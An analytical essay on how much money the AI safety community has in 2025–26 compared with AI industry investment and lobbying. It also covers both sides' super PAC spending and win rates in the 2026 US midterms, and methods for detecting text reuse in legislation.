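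Not all of this money goes to AI safety either. Manifund's table includes the full $35 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025, but only about 86% of that went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which sorts the 89 recommended organisations by topic. The OpenAI Foundation's programme on "AI resilience" also covers the effects of AI on young people and defences against biological and cyber attacks.

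Manifund and Coefficient Giving describe Coefficient's $1 billion differently. Manifund describes it as money for catastrophic risks in general, which would include pandemics. Coefficient's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) assigns it to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" and gives a separate figure for biosecurity of more than $150 million so far in 2026. Coefficient's description is probably more reliable, since it should know its own budget. If Manifund is right, the AI portion is at most about $850 million.

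Grant commitments also differ from annual spending. Coefficient recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. Both grants count towards 2026, though much of the money will pay for work in 2027 and later. Dividing the 2025 grants by McAleese's 1,100 FTEs gives about $515,000 per person, even though many of the people on his list work for companies or governments and aren't paid from these grants. Computing costs explain some of this high figure, and multi-year grants and staff missing from his list probably explain more.

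A cautious version of the 2026 total would leave out the OpenAI Foundation, which has published no list of its AI grants, and Lightcone Commons. It would subtract $150 million for biosecurity from Coefficient's figure and hold Longview and Macroscopic at their 2025 levels. For Astralis, it would count only the $60 million in hand. For the Tactical Opportunities Fund, it would use the $25 million in Trace, Manifund's database of grants, instead of the $40 million that someone privately reported to Manifund. That leaves about $1.14 billion, still twice the 2025 total.

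Funding from at least the largest funder, Coefficient, has grown. It committed $168 million to its AI work in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone.

### How much of it is for policy?

Most of the money is not for influencing governments. The largest recent grants that Coefficient Giving names went to research: $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation working on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), the $70 million to Redwood, and $10 million towards an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety. Epoch is not a lobbying group, though its data may well be useful to officials. However, Coefficient has hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

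Nobody seems to have published a reliable split. Trace lets users break down funding by cause, but Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the labels and that some may be wrong. When a funder doesn't report its grants, Trace uses a guess.

McAleese's staff list gives a rough range for spending on policy work in 2025, assuming that funding is proportional to staff numbers. His table puts 79 FTEs in advocacy, about 7% of everyone he counts, and 7% of $566 million is about $40 million. All non-technical staff make up 45%, which gives an upper figure of about $250 million. That is almost certainly too high, since technical researchers need expensive computing and many of the non-technical staff work on forecasting or theory, or are employed by governments. The lower figure is the safer guide for 2026 because so much of the new money is going to laboratories.

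Five big technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, which falls within this range. But that money paid for direct lobbying on all issues, while most of the community's policy money pays for research, training and salaries in several countries. Campaign donations are separate from both and are covered in the next section.

Policy grants also raise difficulties that laboratory grants don't. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers said it closed partly because of institutional friction over grants to individuals, to companies and to work close to policy. Coefficient has tried to address the conflict-of-interest objection that critics raised in 2023. When it invests in an AI or biosecurity company, it now gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that it has no financial interest in firms its policy grants might affect. The Astralis Foundation,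 which funds governance work in Europe and Asia, refuses donations from the big AI companies and their employees.

### Money that has not arrived yet

If those employees give as much as some of them have promised, the community's funding could multiply again. Fortune (2026) reported in January that all seven co-founders of Anthropic had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Forbes put each founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion, so the pledges came to roughly $21 billion, before accounting for the higher share prices that investors were then discussing. In February the company raised money at a valuation of $380 billion, about double the earlier one, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Less than two weeks later it let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares.

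A stock-market listing by Anthropic would free much more money. When SpaceX listed, roughly 400 current and former employees had stakes worth more than $100 million each, Fortune reported in August. Anthropic had not listed at that point.

The founders have not promised the money to AI safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, presented the pledge as a response to extreme concentration of wealth. Any estimate of how much of this wealth will fund AI safety depends on guesses about when the owners can sell, how fast they will give and which causes they will choose.

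PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, models these guesses explicitly. In the central scenario, money from Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation raises annual funding for AI safety from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, and funding then stays about flat until 2035. The founders supply $3.68 billion of that and the foundation $3.17 billion. The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. If the founders own one percentage point more of Anthropic, annual funding rises by about $326 million. PierreChuzeville calls it a scenario, not a forecast.

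The model also limits how much funding the field can use well. The limit for 2028 is $0.92 billion, 4.2 times the model's 2025 baseline, and about $20 billion accumulates unspent by 2032. Manifund's total for 2026 is already twice the 2028 limit, though the model defines AI safety more narrowly and counts only $0.22 billion for 2025, against $566 million in Manifund's table. Manifund's 2026 total is 3.3 times its own 2025 figure, so the community is on course to do in one year most of the scaling that the model allows over three.

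People inside the field say that a shortage of grantmakers limits how much money is given out. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient, reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. It estimates that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. The post is meant to attract applicants, but the ratio is plausible. Manifund's table has about 140 FTEs of grantmaking staff, including support staff, for $1.85 billion, or about $13 million each.

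Donors and grantees have reason to be wary, since FTX's promised money disappeared in 2022 after people had made plans around it. Coefficient Giving thinks it is unclear how much new money will come, or when. It is expanding now partly because organisations need time to hire before they can use later donations well.

### The totals to compare with

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), puts global corporate investment in AI at $581.7 billion in 2025, up from $253.0 billion in 2024. The total combines mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes, private investment such as venture capital, and public offerings. It varies a lot from year to year, falling from $253.3 billion in 2022 to $201 billion in 2023 before returning to about its 2022 level in 2024.

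Capital spending by the largest technology companies, which covers data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment, is another common comparison. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, up 77%, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Some of this spending, such as Amazon's on warehouses, has nothing to do with AI.

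Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, searched the lobbying disclosures that the US House of Representatives collects for mentions of artificial intelligence, data centres and autonomous vehicles. They found 3,570 lobbyists in 2025, about 26% of all federal lobbyists and up 168% from 1,332 in 2022. Both work for Public Citizen, a campaign group that wants Congress to regulate AI, but anybody can repeat the search.

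According to the paper, any search for specific phrases misses some lobbying. A client who writes "energy infrastructure" may mean data centres. The figure also exaggerates effort, since a lobbyist who mentions AI once in a year counts the same as one who works on nothing else. The total number of federal lobbyists rose by only about 1,000 between 2022 and 2025, while the number working on AI rose by more than 2,200. So over half of the increase must have come from lobbyists, or lobbying jobs, that used to cover other subjects.

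Tanglis and O'Grady prefer to count each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, since one lobbyist may work for several companies. There were 1,672 pairings in 2022 and 6,110 in 2025, an increase of 265%. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the 2025 pairings, and unions, universities, advocacy groups and other clients accounted for the rest.

### Rising or falling?

The table shows the community's share of each total at two dates, calculated from the figures above. The percentages are rough because the sources define their terms differently.

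| Community resource | Compared with | Earlier | Later | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's AI grants | Global corporate AI investment | 0.066% (2024) | 0.060% (2025) | Down |
| All giving in Manifund's table | Capital spending of four companies | 0.14% (2025) | 0.26% (2026, planned) | Up |
| Cautious total for 2026 | Capital spending of four companies | 0.14% (2025) | 0.16% (2026, planned) | Up |
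| Non-technical staff, McAleese's two counts | Federal lobbyists on AI | 7.5% (2022) | 14.0% (2025) | Up |
| Non-technical staff, 2025 list applied to both years | Federal lobbyists on AI | 22% (2022) | 14% (2025) | Down |

Coefficient's AI grants grew by 109% in 2025, while corporate investment in AI grew by 130%. From 2019 to 2025, however, AI safety funding appears to have grown faster than corporate investment. 80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019, or about 0.04% of corporate investment in AI that year. Manifund's $566 million was about 0.10% of corporate investment in 2025. The two funding figures differ in scope, but funding rose 14-fold and investment roughly sixfold, so only a very large error would reverse the comparison.

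If donors give what they plan to in 2026, the community's funding will grow faster than the companies' capital spending. Giving has to exceed about $1.0 billion to keep pace with a 77% increase in that spending. The full total of $1.85 billion is well above this threshold, but the cautious total of $1.14 billion is only about $140 million above it, so giving would grow more slowly than capital spending if a few large grants slipped into 2027. The companies may also raise their planned spending. SiliconANGLE reported in July 2026 that Alphabet had raised its spending forecast again.

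The two rows of the table show the non-technical field's staff growing either 1.7-fold or fivefold over three years in which the number of AI lobbyists grew 2.7-fold. The true figure for the field lies somewhere in between, so the data don't show which group grew faster. The most recent year looks better for the community. The number of AI lobbyists grew by 66% in 2023 and 40% in 2024, but by only 15% in 2025. McAleese's estimate of 30% a year for non-technical staff is twice that latest rate, and is probably an underestimate.

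### Choosing a total

Corporate investment is a poor measure of effort to shape policy. About $214 billion of the 2025 total was mergers and acquisitions, in which money passes from buyers to the previous owners. If one AI company buys another for $10 billion, the community's share of investment falls, even though no one has done any more lobbying. Companies also don't expand their political work in proportion to the money they raise. Because most of this money isn't spent on influencing AI rules, the community's 0.1% share doesn't indicate how likely it is to get the policies it wants.

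Investment and capital spending do help show whether safety work is keeping up with the technology, but numbers of researchers are a closer comparison. A commenter on McAleese's analysis estimated from the growth of AI companies that the number of people improving AI capabilities was rising by 30% to 40% a year, against 21% for technical safety staff. At those rates, the ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers would shrink by about a tenth every year.

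For some questions, only the community's absolute size matters. Its ability to do a difficult piece of research, for example, depends on how many able people it has, regardless of how many others are working on something else. McAleese compared AI safety with projects such as the Human Genome Project, for which he gives about 3,000 researchers, and concluded that a few thousand focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. He got the comparison figures from ChatGPT with web search, so they are only approximate.

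For policy in Washington, the number of lobbyists is the best available total for comparison, but dividing the community's staff by it overstates the community's share, because most of its non-technical staff are not lobbyists and many work elsewhere. Of the 489 in McAleese's count, 155 belong to organizations headquartered in Europe: the European AI Office, the British AI Security Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Leverhulme Centre and the Ada Lovelace Institute. His list has 79 FTEs in advocacy worldwide, fewer than the 91 lobbyists that the US Chamber of Commerce alone had reporting work on AI in 2025. The Chamber's lobbyists also cover other subjects, which narrows the gap in hours, but they have long-standing contacts in Congress.

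Companies also don't lobby on AI as a single opposing bloc. Software and services companies accounted for 1,448 of the 6,110 pairings, and hospitals, banks and weapons manufacturers lobby on AI too. Many of them presumably want contracts or a rule about their own industry and have no view on frontier models.

A fairer comparison would count the lobbyists of the community's own organisations in the same disclosure files and in the same way. The 18% that belongs to non-corporate clients is a high upper limit on the community's share, since those clients also include unions and universities.

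## Did more election money bring more influence in 2026?

The community's own organisations do a tiny amount of lobbying in Washington compared with the companies. But in the November 2026 midterms, groups that wanted stricter AI rules outspent groups that wanted lighter ones, and several of their candidates won. It is much harder to say whether they won because of the money, or whose influence the money represents.

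### Two networks of super PACs

Most of this spending came from super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with the candidates they support. Super PACs have to name their donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret, so the original source of the money often remains unknown.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. It wants a "consistent national regulatory framework" (Leading the Future, 2025), which in practice means one light set of federal rules in place of differing state laws. It has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican one, American Mission.

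Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First to back candidates who want to regulate AI (Gold, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, 2025). Public First favours stricter rules and wants states to stay free to write their own. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, is tied to three super PACs (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and the third supports both.

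### What each side spent

After the election, NDTV Profit reported that Public First had spent more than $63 million, by the group's own numbers, and Leading the Future at least $54 million. CNBC's count of federal filings up to 20 October, summarised in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, gives lower totals of about $34 million for the Leading the Future network and $39 million for the groups seeking stronger safeguards. In June, Fortune (2026) published an earlier tally from the newsletter Transformer.

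| Count | For lighter rules | For stricter rules | Stricter side's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late June (Fortune) | $22M | $28M | 56% |
| Filings to 20 October (UA.News, from CNBC) | $34M | $39M | 53% |
| After the election (NDTV Profit) | $54M | $63M | 54% |

The counts show a similar balance between the two sides but different totals, partly because CNBC's count stopped two weeks before the vote. It also covered only federal candidates, so it left out the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on ads for Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Public First passed $3 million to another committee that backed Scott Wiener in California. These amounts are far smaller than the $20 million or more missing on each side. The rest may be late advertising or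 costs that the groups include in their totals but the filings leave out.

CNBC's figures also have a gap, at least in summary, because the parts add up to $73 million but the stated total is $78.5 million. The 74% given for primaries is correct only against the larger total, so the missing $5.5 million probably went to general elections.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), another analysis of the filings, covered the two main networks but not the smaller groups. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and about $8.5 million afterwards, according to *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (Arab48, 2026), an Arabic news report on the analysis.

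Pledges are a much worse guide than any of these. Leading the Future announced $140 million in commitments. It spent at least $54 million and still held $30 million after the election, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026). That leaves up to $56 million that it may never have received or may have spent on other things. Another group, linked to the Trump White House, promised $100 million, but Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no sign of any spending almost three months later.

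So the stricter side had slightly more than half of the two camps' combined money. Its true share is probably lower, because neither column includes Meta's separate super PAC against state AI rules. Both networks spent far less than Elon Musk, who put more than $445 million into the election.

### Win rates

Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, and 10 of them (59%) won. Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races (85%), with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit reported the results. At face value, these figures would mean that the side that spent less had far more influence.

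But Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won without its money. If its 48 candidates had an average chance of 85% before its spending, 41 wins is what one would expect even if its ads had no effect. If Public First's 17 candidates had even chances on average, one would expect them to win eight or nine races without its help, typically give or take two by chance. Ten wins in so few races could mean that its ads did nothing, or that they added ten percentage points to each candidate's chance.

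A safe seat can still have a competitive primary, where the dominant party picks its candidate. In the spring, Leading the Future put $1.5 million into contested primaries in three Republican-held districts, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. By summer it had won 25 of its 28 primaries, lost one and had two still to come, and Public First had won all but one of its 11 races, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The easiest way to get a record this good is to back front-runners, whether or not the ads change the result.

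The networks mostly avoided close races in the general election. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), citing Sledge's analysis, reports that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races. Leading the Future mostly lost when it took risks. Groups linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points. Several of Public First's Republicans also lost. Voters swung to the Democrats that year, so a group's win rate depends partly on how many of its candidates were Democrats.

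Winning candidates don't always vote the way their backers hope, either. After the $2 million in ads, Donalds endorsed state AI rules that Leading the Future's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails".

Public First's best results were probably the elections of Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel to the House of Representatives. Wiener wrote SB 1047, the vetoed California AI bill, and a later AI bill that became law. Rutinel worked on Colorado's AI law and made it central to his campaign (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Both can draft an AI bill and explain it to colleagues, which few members of Congress can do.

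It is less clear that they owe their seats to Public First. Two-thirds of voters said in the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and dozens of Democrats won on anti-tech platforms, many presumably without Public First's help. Money may have mattered more for Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who received more than $1.6 million in help in her March primary. NDTV Profit calls her win narrow, but Miller and colleagues write that she "sailed to primary victory".

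Two new allies also can't pass a law by themselves. A federal bill needs the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature, so blocking one is easier than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman made the same point after the election. But his group needs a federal law too, because it wants Congress to override state laws it dislikes, and those stay in force if nothing passes.

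### New York's 12th district

The best-known race of the cycle was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had been the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, a state law on transparency for AI developers. Leading the Future chose him as the only candidate it would oppose. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* compares this with the crypto industry's super PAC Fairshake, which spent more than $40 million in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and so warn other politicians off. (Brown won a Senate seat again in November 2026.)

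Think Big spent about $8 million against Bores, while Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $15 million for him. You Can Push Back, with money from the crypto executive Chris Larsen, added $3.3 million, and DREAM NYC, whose backers include AI workers and people with links to effective altruism, added $2.5 million. Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, 39% to 35%.

Lasher won with roughly $18 million spent on his side, against roughly $21 million on the losing side. His total includes at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Leaving out Bloomberg's money makes it look as if the losing side outspent Lasher's by more than two to one. Lasher also had the endorsements of the governor and of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and had been the favourite from the beginning.

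Polls and betting odds don't settle how much the AI money affected the race. On Kalshi, a prediction market, Bores's chance of winning rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 to 31% on the eve of the vote. Lasher's chance also rose, from 61% to 68%, so much of Bores's gain must have come from other candidates' falling odds. Bores trailed by nine points in an April poll. Polls in May had him either ahead or no more than four points behind, and he lost by four. Much of the money supporting him arrived after most of the April gap had closed. This fits the view that the late ads did little, though the polls are too noisy to rule out an effect of a few points either way.

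Leading the Future may even have helped Bores. Its attacks turned a local primary into a national story, which brought him much friendly coverage and drew money to his side. The attacks also cost the group donations. After the race, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of a planned $25 million donation, about three times what the group had spent against Bores. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again. Leading the Future got the election result it wanted and Public First did not, but their spending may have had almost no influence on who took the seat.

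### Does concentrated money defeat itself?

Anton Leicht, who argued in 2025 that the community lacked political leverage, drew a lesson from this race a few weeks later in *The Flood*. He expects employees of AI companies to put large sums into politics after their firms go public. Only a handful of safety organisations in Washington can take such money, and he thinks they mostly rely on the same strategy, working with labour unions, child-safety groups and populists to defeat weak federal bills while they wait for a better one. One of his examples is their campaign against the Great American AI Act, a draft that traded federal safety rules for limits on state laws.

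He objects that a small, recognisable cluster is easy to attack. Each network wants to show that it can decide whether candidates win or lose, so when one endorses a candidate, the other has a reason to spend in the same race. Opponents don't have to spend as much, he says, because enough focused attention can cancel a larger effort. He also reports that congressional leaders were encouraging members to avoid taking any position on AI.

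In the contest model, an extra dollar has no effect if it prompts enough opposing money to keep the ratio between the two sides the same. With $19 million on one side and $8 million on the other, 42 cents from the smaller side is enough to offset an extra dollar from the larger. However, Leicht's claim that a smaller sum cancelled a larger one relies heavily on this race, and it looks weaker once Bloomberg's $10 million is counted.

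His second argument is that political spending has diminishing returns. The first money goes to persuading politicians to care, by finding a message that suits their voters and giving them a reason to stick to it. Any well-funded group with a few allies can do that. After that, more money goes into winning elections, where each extra million does little. He would therefore spread the money over many groups with different politics, so that a hawkish Republican and a left-wing populist could each find a safety organisation to work with.

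Leicht takes the case for concentration seriously. Its supporters say that Democrats will write the rules for technology, and that no Democrat can win against labour, child-safety groups, industry and public opinion at once. They conclude that a donor should join the one coalition that can succeed, or give to something like malaria nets. Leicht replies that this overrates what extra campaign money can buy. He adds that safety advocates made his point themselves when they predicted that Leading the Future would fail, arguing that once voters care about AI, the merits of a position matter more than the money behind it.

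Events in November supported that last point better than the rest of his argument. Sledge said candidates in the general election were presenting themselves as tougher on AI, so the silence Leicht feared did not last. But it is hard to credit Public First with this, because public opinion was moving the same way. Leicht's fear of a backlash against AI money also has some support. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 3,000 likely voters, about three-quarters said support from an AI super PAC would make them less likely to back a candidate. Such answers exaggerate the effect on actual votes, because voters may not know who paid for an ad.

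It is also uncertain whether many small groups would attract less hostility than a few large ones. Ngo (2024) argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* that the wider world resists anyone who appears to be gathering power, whatever their motives. A later reviewer gave the post a score of zero, arguing that in America any issue that becomes prominent becomes polarised. If the reviewer is right, splitting up the money would change whom opponents attack but do little to stop the attacks. Public First plans to stay on its present course, and its post-election memo sets out a 2028 campaign covering races from the presidency to state legislatures.

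### What lobbying and campaign money usually buy

One election is a small sample. For *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed a random sample of 98 issues that Washington lobbyists were working on around 2000. They chose the issues by asking lobbyists what they had worked on most recently, so that famous fights wouldn't dominate the sample. They interviewed more than 300 people and tracked the issues for about four years. Policy didn't change on roughly six issues in ten, and a side's resources were only weakly linked to its success. One reason they give is that existing policy already reflects past victories of the wealthy, so new money mostly defends it. Another is that rich and poor groups are often on the same side.

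Campaign donations also seem to have little influence on legislators. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, reviewed about 40 studies of whether donations change how members of Congress vote. In three out of four cases, donations had no statistically significant effect or had the opposite of the expected effect. They also noted that campaigns for federal office cost about $3 billion in 1999–2000, a small sum if it could buy decisions by a government that spends trillions. They concluded that most donors give as a way of participating in politics, much as people give to other causes they care about.

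Lobbying can be profitable even when its average effect on policy is small. Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, collected data on federal energy legislation and the energy industry's lobbying during the 2007–08 Congress. In her model, firms choose how much to spend to raise or lower the chance that a policy becomes law, which partly accounts for lobbyists choosing which policies to lobby on. Spending had a statistically significant but very small effect on that chance. The firms' average return was still over 130%, because energy policies are worth so much to them.

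Kang's result is the most useful of the three for judging 2026. An effect that small would be undetectable in 17 congressional races, but it could still be worth paying for if the stakes are high enough, and members of the AI safety community think they are enormous. However, Kang could estimate what a policy was worth to a firm, and nobody has a comparable figure for a safer AI law. All three works use data from before 2010, when super PACs did not exist. They study lobbying and donations to politicians, whereas a super PAC tries to change who gets elected, which might work better or worse.

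### Whose influence does the money measure?

Many people treated Public First as Anthropic's political arm. When the company gave its first $20 million in February 2026, Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* described a gift to a group that backs congressional candidates. In April, Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reported that the company had barred the group from spending the money on federal elections. By September, Anthropic had given another $20 million. Anthropic says neither gift can be used to influence any federal, state or local candidate's election. If the group followed that restriction, none of the $40 million belongs in the $63 million.

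The gifts can still help in elections. A nonprofit like Public First Action usually has to keep election work below half of its spending, so every dollar Anthropic gives for public education lets it spend almost a dollar of someone else's money on candidates. Transformer argued that Anthropic's name alone had helped by making the group look like a match for Leading the Future. Public First Action's super PACs had disclosed only $3.48 million of spending at the time, and Transformer said the group might be "a paper tiger". That judgement no longer held by November, when the group claimed a total 18 times as large.

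Much less is public about who gave the rest. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to one of the super PACs (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Scripps News reported in September that half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action had come from Anthropic. But the group had already announced $80 million in June, when Anthropic had given only $20 million. If Anthropic's second gift came on top of that $80 million, the total was at least $100 million and Anthropic's share was at most 40%. Either way, tens of millions came from donors the public can't identify, some of whom may belong to the AI safety community in its narrow sense.

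Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic's money as industry money. Its total of more than $180 million covers donations from AI developers, executives and investors on both sides, and it treats them all as attempts to buy favourable policy. Lasher saw it that way too, and promised in his victory speech to take no cues from "the two big AI companies". The elections can't show whether he was right about Public First, because Anthropic and the community want much the same rules. A bill that the community wants and Anthropic opposes would be a better test.

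Some of the political money around Anthropic clearly isn't the AI safety community's. The company gave $900,000 to California Democratic committees and voter-turnout efforts days before the election, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic’s $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026), which relays a New York Post report. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, gave $250,000 to a Republican super PAC, according to Shultz's *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (2026). These donations look like those of an ordinary company and its executives seeking allies in both parties.

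Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November, and each of its seven co-founders stood to hold nearly $18 billion in shares, according to Freedom Bunker's *Republicans Fear Anthropic’s IPO Will Create ‘200 George Soroses’* (2026). If they keep their pledge to give away 80% of their wealth, they will donate about $100 billion. Public First's $63 million would be less than 0.1% of that. Freedom Bunker is a partisan site repeating anonymous quotes from the New York Post, so its account of Republican opinion is weak evidence. Still, one of those sources said Republicans were writing their own "political death warrant" by allowing the listing, which suggests that some opponents were preparing for this money before anyone had spent it.

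## How can the text of laws show whose proposals were adopted?

Laws are public, and so are many of the proposals that groups send to legislators, so researchers can compare them, which they do in two main ways. Some look for text reuse, meaning wording that appears in both a group's proposal and a later bill or law. Others measure preference attainment, meaning how closely the final law matches what the group asked for, whatever the wording. Preference attainment catches ideas that a legislator has reworded, which text reuse misses, but it also gives a group credit for things that would have happened without it.

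### Counting shared words

A small invented example shows how text reuse works. In January a safety group publishes a model clause, a ready-made text for legislators to use:

"Beginning January 1, 2027, a developer shall publish a safety plan before it releases a covered model."

In March a legislator introduces a bill with this clause:

"Beginning January 1, 2027, a large developer shall publish a safety plan before it releases a frontier model."

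1. Cut each clause into every run of five consecutive words. The group's clause has 17 words and so 13 runs. The bill's clause has 18 words and 14 runs.
2. Count the runs that appear in both. There are seven. Six come from the stretch "developer shall publish a safety plan before it releases a", and the other is "Beginning January 1, 2027, a".
3. Take out boilerplate, the stock phrases that turn up in bills on any subject. The run with the date goes. That leaves six shared runs out of the group's remaining 12, or 50%.
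4. Check the dates. The group published first, so the legislator could have copied its clause. But if a bill in another state had the same ten words the previous autumn, both might have copied that bill.

The number of shared runs depends on the length chosen, and the two clauses share only one run of ten words. Short runs pick up coincidences, and long runs miss lightly edited text. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) therefore counts shared runs of five, eight and ten words across official guidance for schools. One of its examples is a passage that West Virginia's and Utah's guidance share with a template from TeachAI, a group that advises schools. The counts alone can't show who copied whom.

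A more flexible method finds the best-matching stretch of two texts even if they differ slightly. It uses the Smith-Waterman algorithm, devised in 1981 to match genetic sequences. One common version adds two points for each matching word and subtracts one for each mismatch or gap. In the invented clauses, 16 words match, "covered" is mismatched with "frontier", and "large" has no counterpart, so the score is 32 − 2 = 30.

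Boilerplate inflates this score too. Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, deal with it by comparing each match with 1,000 others picked at random:

adjusted score = raw score × (1 − average similarity to the other matches)

If a match's vocabulary has an average similarity of 0.4 to that of the other matches, on a scale from 0 to 1, a score of 30 falls to 18. The score of a match made up entirely of stock phrases like "be it enacted by the Senate" would fall far more.

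### What the detectors find and miss

American state legislators often introduce bills that lobby groups have written for them. The best-known tool for detecting this is described in Burgess and colleagues' *The Legislative Influence Detector* (2016), which reports 14,137 cases in which a state bill reused text from a model bill and 45,405 in which it reused text from another bill. The database held more than 500,000 bills and 2,400 model bills, according to the project's page, Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*. Comparing every pair of documents could have taken thousands of years, so a search engine first picked the 100 documents most similar to each bill, and the algorithm aligned only those. The page's main example is a 2015 Wisconsin abortion bill that matches a 2012 Louisiana bill almost word for word.

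The team found that matches were mostly good only when they scored above 100. At two points per word, that takes at least 50 matching words, so the detector would miss the invented clause even if the legislator had copied it word for word. The detector also could not find copying from model bills that lobbyists kept private, gave no credit for synonyms, and could miss a bill rewritten to avoid detection. When the team published its data, it had not yet compared bills within the same state, so a detector built that way could not have linked two successive California bills.

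Linder and colleagues tested the same algorithm on the same collection of bills. They took 1,000 bills that the National Conference of State Legislatures had sorted into tables by subject and checked whether pairs with high scores came from the same table. Pairs scoring above 100 usually did, but most pairs from the same table scored lower. On a summary measure that runs from 0 to 1, the algorithm scored 0.17, a simple comparison of vocabulary scored 0.15 and random guessing scored 0.06. A high score is therefore good evidence that two bills contain similar policy, but a low score is little evidence that they don't. The test also checked only whether bills shared a subject, not whether one copied the other.

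USA TODAY and The Arizona Republic set a strict cutoff when they compared nearly a million bills with more than 2,100 model bills, according to the Center for Public Integrity. They scored each match out of 100, based on the longest shared string of words and the number of shared strings of at least five and at least ten words. They reported only bills that scored 80 or more, which left out about 10,000 others that legislators had probably copied in part.

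Most model bills seem to have no recognizable copies among state bills. In *Lobbyists' model legislation unmasked*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, researchers matched only 360 of more than 1,800 model bills to groups of similar state bills. So if a safety group publishes a model bill and finds no copies, that result is typical.

Some legislators copy much more than others. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, Hertel-Fernandez (2022) found that lawmakers rely on bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a pro-business group, when they lack the time and resources to write their own, especially if they share the group's outlook. Text reuse should therefore be easiest to find where legislators have few staff. California's legislators have a lot of staff support. When SB 53, one of the state's AI bills, came before an Assembly committee in July 2025, the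 committee's analysis included proposals for six substantive additions and a rewrite of the enforcement provisions. A group could influence a bill like that through conversations with staff, and almost none of its own wording would appear in the text.

### Scoring a list of requests

To measure preference attainment, a researcher lists what a group asked for, preferably using requests recorded before the outcome, since afterwards people tend to remember wanting what they got. The researcher then scores each request against the final law, for example 1 if the law grants it, 0.5 if it grants part of it and 0 if it doesn't, and averages the scores. The researcher also scores other groups this way, because a score of 60% means little without knowing whether the group's opponents got 30% or 90%.

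California makes it easy to identify a bill's backers because it records the outside groups that champion the bill, called sponsors, as well as the legislator who introduces it, called the author. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), Scott Wiener's SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which belongs to the AI safety community on any definition; Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group; and Economic Security California Action, which works mainly on economic issues. The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill.

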